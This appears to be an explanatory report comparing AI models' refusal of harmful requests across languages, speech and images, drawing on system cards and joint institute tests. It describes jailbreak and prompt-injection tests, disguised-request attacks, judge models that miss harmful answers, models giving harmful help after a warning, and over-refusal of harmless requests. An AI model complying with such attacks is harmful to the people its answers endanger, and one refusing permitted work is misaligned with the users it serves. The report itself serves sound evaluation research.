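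Delegation is a sensible way to close a safety gap between channels, because the model with the best refusal training can answer requests from all of them. But it doesn't protect the user when the voice model treats a harmful request as simple enough to answer alone. For that case, OpenAI has classifiers that monitor the conversation live and can interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

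The card gives no failure rates for noise and interruptions, which OpenAI reported as a weakness in 2024. Red teamers tested GPT-Live with distorted audio and without its classifiers, in an early round before any safety training and in two later rounds. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes for the problems red teamers had found were robust. People outside the company can't tell how much more often a noisy request succeeds than a clear one, or whether that difference has changed since 2024.

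### Seven languages in Anthropic's system cards

The most detailed figures on languages come from two cards that Anthropic published in February 2026. It ran the same harmful requests in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The table subtracts the harmless rates in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 card from 100, which gives the percentage of harmful answers:

| Language | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
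|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| French | 1.59 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Russian | 2.02 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Arabic | 1.87 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 2.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Chinese | 2.73 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Korean | 2.98 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Anthropic gives no error margins for individual languages. Its margins for all seven combined imply roughly 8,000 answers per language, if it divided the answers evenly. In that case, the margins for the figures in the table would be between about 0.1 and 0.4 points.

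Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gave harmful answers about twice as often in Korean as in English, a small but clear gap of 1.6 percentage points. In Sonnet 4.6, released less than five months later, the gap was 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. The gap between Chinese and English also shrank, from 1.3 points to 0.1.

A gap can shrink because a model becomes safer in general, as the formula from Zhang and colleagues predicts, but that explains only part of the change here. The English rate fell by 57 percent. The same proportional drop would have left the Korean rate at about 1.3 percent, but it fell to 0.69 percent. Something in Sonnet 4.6's training helped Korean more than English, though Anthropic doesn't say what.

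Sonnet 4.6 also refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.5 did. The rate rose from 0.13 to 0.94 percent in Hindi, but only from 0.04 to 0.21 percent in English. Of the seven languages, Hindi had the largest proportional fall in harmful answers, at about 91 percent, and the largest rise in refusals of harmless requests, so part of its improvement may come from general caution.

In both Opus models, English was the least safe of the seven languages, as Zhang and colleagues found for some other models. Greater caution in other languages may explain some of this. Opus 4.6 refused 1.09 percent of harmless requests in Arabic and 1.06 percent in Hindi, compared with 0.37 percent in English. Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution and helpfulness slightly differently across languages. But over-refusal in Russian was as low as in English, and Russian still had fewer than half as many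 harmful answers as English.

Current models handle most of the prompts in this test easily, and Anthropic describes it as nearly saturated. It therefore wrote a harder set, in which harmful requests hide their purpose better, but ran it only in English. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 0.82 percent of the harder requests, no more than its English rate on the easy ones. Disguised requests in Korean or Hindi might be a tougher test, because the model would have to detect their harmful purpose in a language it handles less well.

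None of the seven is a low-resource language like Zulu or Yoruba. Hindi comes closest, and Ifebi and colleagues put it in the third of their four tiers. Anthropic started to cover languages with less text in the Sonnet 4.6 card, but it describes those tests as measuring how accurate the model's answers are compared with English, so they don't test refusals.

OpenAI had done something similar in 2024, when it published GPT-4o's results in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On grade-school science questions in Yoruba, GPT-4 had answered 31.7 percent correctly, not much better than guessing, and GPT-4o answered 65.8 percent. In Amharic, the score rose from 27.4 to 71.4 percent. In this part of the system card, OpenAI measured knowledge, truthfulness and reading but did not measure refusals. Yet mismatched generalization predicts that a gap will open when a model becomes able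 to answer in a language that its refusal training has hardly covered.

### Scores that can't be joined into one series

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 0.36 percent of requests in the seven languages. In July, Claude Opus 5 did so for 3.66 percent, but on a newer version of the test. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 2.54 percent on that version, about one point lower. Most of the difference between the February and July figures may therefore come from changes to the prompts or the grading. The July card doesn't include Opus 4.6, so it gives no direct way to link the two figures.

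Small changes also matter when scores are this close to perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both February cards, and its rate of harmful answers in English was 1.00 percent in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card and 1.35 percent in the Sonnet 4.6 card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the test. This 0.35-point difference is larger than the gap between English and any other language except Hindi in Sonnet 4.6's results.

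Developers have good reason to change a test once every model scores above 99 percent, because it can then detect little except a serious decline. For this reason, OpenAI replaced its standard tests with harder ones built around the mistakes of its existing models. It warns readers not to compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. Both companies rerun a few older models on each new test, which gives a fair comparison across one or two generations, but a gap that closed slowly over five generations would be hard to see.

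Anthropic broke down its results by language in February. In July, it tested the same seven languages but published only the combined rate, and it did the same for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic says that Opus 5's extra failures were mainly about illegal drugs and disordered eating, but the combined rate doesn't show whether they were also concentrated in one language. The small Korean gap of 2025 could therefore have returned without appearing in the published figures.

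Companies' own test results aren't comparable with each other, because each company writes its own prompts and decides what counts as harmful. Outside teams avoid this problem by running the same tests on several companies' models, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did with seven models in text and images.

### How long the repairs took

The interval between a failure and its repair can be estimated only when both have a date. This table includes the clearest cases from the launch reports, along with the Zulu failure that Yong and colleagues found:

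| Failure | Earlier evidence | Later evidence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks as screenshots | Early GPT-4V, before September 2023 | Launch version, September 2023 | Improved before public release |
| Harmful requests in Zulu | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-4o, first released in May 2024 | About a year |
| Noisy or interrupted speech | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-Live, July 2026, without rates | Unknown |
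| Harmful requests in Korean and Chinese | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Under five months |

GPT-4V is the only case in which the developer describes the failure, the changes it made and the result, but it is unclear when the problem was found. OpenAI took at most six months to address it if outside testers found it after March 2023, and longer if its own staff found it in 2022.

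For Zulu, two academic teams tested two different models released about a year apart, and OpenAI hasn't said what it changed. GPT-4o may have learned to refuse in Zulu through special training or by becoming better at the language. The interval for Korean and Chinese is also just the time between two releases, so Anthropic could have fixed the problem in a week and then waited months to release the model.

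Any repair made by training has that delay, because users get it only with a new version of the model. Developers can change standing instructions and classifiers more quickly. When Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 too readily answered a question about machining a firearm part, it adjusted the product's instructions and planned to keep looking for improvements after launch.

On claude.ai, where Anthropic's safety instructions apply, Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 1.46 percent of requests, compared with 3.66 percent for the bare model, which runs without those instructions. The instructions may not account for the whole difference, because the model always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while the figure for the bare model mixes answers with and without reasoning. Opus 5 also refused more harmless requests on claude.ai, 0.47 percent compared with 0.09 percent for the bare model. Companies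 that build their own products on the bare model don't get these instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards if their users may include children or people with bad intentions.

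## Independent tests of several models at once, and errors in the measurements

Government institutes and a university team have recently run the same safety tests on several developers' models. Their results depend heavily on who or what graded the answers.

### A joint test in ten languages

In early 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) led a test with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

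The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. People judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't identify which model is which. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, and none fell more than about 10 to 15 points behind. Japanese and Mandarin also did worse than English, although both have plenty of text available for training.

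Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and, in most languages, strongest for intellectual property. Japan's team found that jailbreaking prompts succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English on one model, and 33 percent and 23 percent on the other. In the Korean team's tests, the attack worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. If language made no difference, the two counts would be close to equal.

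However, these prompts came from a test of prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the model's earlier instructions, so they mostly did not test whether models refuse harmful requests. Some of the published examples ask for a secret password or another customer's bank balance. The institutes also put the developer's instructions and the user's attack in one message, which made it harder for the model to distinguish which to follow. The large Japanese and Korean gaps are therefore better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of how they respond to requests for help with a crime.

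English was not the safest language in every category. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The average gap between French and English was only about 1 point, but it combined larger gaps in opposite directions. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better on requests for private information and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection.

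The institutes have since run another joint exercise to test AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, with separate sections on eight languages, including Hindi. Its tasks differ from those in the chat test, so the results can't show whether the gaps of early 2025 have closed.

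### How a model judge can hide a gap

A third model also graded the answers in the 2025 test, and the institutes compared its grades with those of their own staff. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages: 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean.

The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

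Not all of this disagreement affects the attack success rate. In French, people and the judge agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97 percent of the time. They disagreed more often about whether it counted as a refusal, which probably explains most of the 8.3 percent.

Japan's team published full counts for 400 Japanese prompts on each model:

| Model | Unacceptable answers found by people | Of these, flagged by the judge | Rate according to people (%) | Rate according to the judge (%) |
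|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

The judge missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. It never flagged an answer that people accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer.

If a judge raises no false alarms, the rate it reports is:

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers the judge catches

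Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of English requests and 20 percent of Japanese ones, and that the judge catches 90 percent of the harmful answers in English but only 50 percent in Japanese. The judge then reports rates of 9 and 10 percent, so a real gap of 10 points looks like a gap of 1 point. If it catches only 37 percent in Japanese, as it did for Model 2, the reported Japanese rate falls to 7.4 percent, which makes the model look safer in Japanese than in English.

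Dividing the measured rate by the share of harmful answers caught corrects for the missed ones, but estimating that share requires human grades in the same language. The estimate for Model 1 is based on only 81 harmful answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 61 percent. A measured rate of 10 percent could then mean a true rate of about 16 to 25 percent.

Judges also mark safe answers as unsafe, as Kenya's team found with some Swahili answers. In Farsi, the judge rejected a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition but accepted the English version, in which the hero had a Western name.

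False alarms matter most when a model rarely fails. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time in both English and Korean, and the judge wrongly flags 3 percent of the safe answers in Korean but none in English. The measured Korean rate will be about 4 percent. The resulting 3-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, yet it is larger than the 1.6-point gap between Korean and English that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

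### Human graders disagree too

Human grades are the best standard available, but they also contain errors. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their verdict on a second reading. The Telugu and Farsi answers each had only one grader.

The graders in Japan could see the judge's verdict while they made their own decisions. This may have made them more likely to agree with it, and could partly explain why they never overruled it when it flagged an answer. Independent grading might have found more disagreement.

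The grading rules also caused problems. They required Canada's Cantonese grader to accept an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning. The grader questioned this rule. Elsewhere, graders rejected answers that followed the same pattern, and the institutes counted the judge's acceptance of them as its most common mistake. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. The graders may account for the rest.

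### Why 54 percent and 97 percent don't compare text with images

The joint test used two open models that were already well behind the best commercial ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested more recent systems. Five of their seven models answer questions in text, and the other two only generate images. These are the percentages of safe answers from the five:

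| Model | Ordinary text tests | Text attacks | Ordinary image tests | Image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 72.0 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

All five models look much safer against image attacks than text attacks, by 43 points for GPT-5.2, but the two tests used different attacks. For text, Ma and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with 30 attack methods, including programs that adapt to the model's replies over several messages. For images, they used existing collections of prompts and left out attacks that repeatedly query the model, because these were slow and unstable.

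This probably explains much of the difference. In the text tests, adaptive attacks stayed effective, while fixed templates had limited success. GPT-5.2 scored higher against the image attacks than on ordinary image tests, which suggests the attacks were not especially hard for it. Attackers who adapted their images to the model might get very different results.

The text score also depends on how the judge, a safety model called Qwen3Guard, labeled mixed answers. It labeled 80.8 percent of GPT-5.2's answers under attack as refusals but only 54.3 percent as safe, so it must have labeled at least 26 percent as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can begin by refusing and then give harmful help. But if the judge wrongly labeled some genuine refusals unsafe, GPT-5.2 is safer than its score suggests.

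Even the ordinary text scores combine tests of different things. Qwen3-VL's average is 11 points below GPT-5.2's, almost entirely because Qwen3-VL scored only 45 percent on a multiple-choice test of social bias. The two models had identical scores on SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests.

### A multilingual score that doesn't measure refusal

Ma and colleagues also rank the five models on "multilingual safety" in 18 languages. They gave each model prompts and answers and asked it to decide whether the content was safe, so the score measures how well a model would work as a judge or safety classifier. A model could recognize every harmful request in Hindi and still answer all of them, much as Sarvam-30B answered requests it had represented internally as harmful.

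The score is an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are really harmful (precision) with the share of harmful items that the model flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Model 1's Japanese answers, the judge in the joint test had a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the harmful answers. Its F1 was still a respectable-looking 0.67, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's average across the four parts of the multilingual test.

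GPT-5.2 had the highest average, at 77.5 percent. Grok is last in the summary, at 45.97 percent, but its detailed results average about 62 percent, which would put it ahead of Doubao, at 52 percent. Grok's score for compliance with regulations is also 45.97, so the summary figure may be a copying error.

We can learn little about refusals from these results, but they are useful for choosing judges. On a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts, GPT-5.2's F1 ranged only from 0.84 to 0.88 across 17 languages. It varied much more on a set built from different countries' AI rules, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 in English and 0.55 in both Arabic and Hindi when judging answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.49 in English to 0.26 in Arabic.

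The rules behind this set differ from country to country, so some of the variation may come from harder rules rather than weaker language skills. Judges might do even worse in Yoruba, which has less training text than any of the 18 languages.

### From 97 percent safe to 3 percent

In the report's most striking language result, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97 percent of the time in English and 3 percent in Chinese under an attack that disguised the requests. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the result is an extreme case from a test with 30 attacks and five models.

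It also reverses Zhang and colleagues' result for translated requests without a disguise, where Grok was least safe in English. The model versions and requests may differ between the studies, but the contrast suggests that a model's safety gap between channels on plain requests may not hold under attack. A developer could test plain requests, find that the model responds more safely in Chinese than in English, and miss a serious weakness.

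### Does the model fail, or the classifier?

AI companies acknowledge that their own tests cover few languages. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on tests for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the brief, most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones.

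The Forum's evidence on failures outside English comes from published research, including the Singapore-led test and Zhang and colleagues' paper. It gives no results from companies' internal tests. It also cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which recognize the need for better multilingual abilities and for tests in under-represented languages, but it mentions no deadline or minimum number of languages.

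The brief leaves open whether failures outside English come from the model, from the classifiers around it, or from both. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of English requests and the classifier misses one in ten of those answers, so users receive harmful help 1 percent of the time. If that rate is 5 percent in Swahili, the model could be failing on 50 percent of requests while the classifier works as well as it does in English, or the model could still be failing on 10 percent while the classifier misses half of the harmful answers.

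A test of the finished product gives 5 percent in both cases, but a weak model needs more refusal training, while a weak classifier needs better coverage of Swahili. Neither large comparison can show which weakness is more common, because the joint test used open-weight models outside any company's product, and Ma and colleagues left platform-specific safeguards out of their study.

### What a sound comparison needs

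The institutes behind the joint test belong to an international network, NAAIMES, which published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers use the same graders and scoring rules throughout, check model judges against people, run several trials and report the uncertainty in their results. Together with the Forum's advice and the errors described above, this suggests four requirements for measuring a channel gap:

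- Testers should match the attack as well as the requests and the number of tries, and publish how many requests succeeded in only one channel, as the Korean team did.
- Native speakers should check the translations and grade a sample of answers in every language without seeing the judge's verdicts. For each language, testers should report how many harmful answers the judge missed and how many safe ones it flagged.
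- Testers should collect several answers to each request and use enough different requests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent, they need roughly 770 requests in each channel. Repeating a few requests many times doesn't replace a large set, because those few may be unusual.
- Testers should run the model with its classifiers switched off, then test the complete product.

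The joint test came close on the first two points, but it used only a single run for its results, after repeated runs in a few languages had given similar figures. On the last point, Singapore AISI now argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) for more testing of complete systems, because people use AI through applications rather than bare models.

The network's guidance mainly covers tests of ability and explicitly excludes refusal tests and attacks on safeguards. Its next guidance will emphasize agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, each team that measures refusals across languages, images or speech has to choose its own rules.
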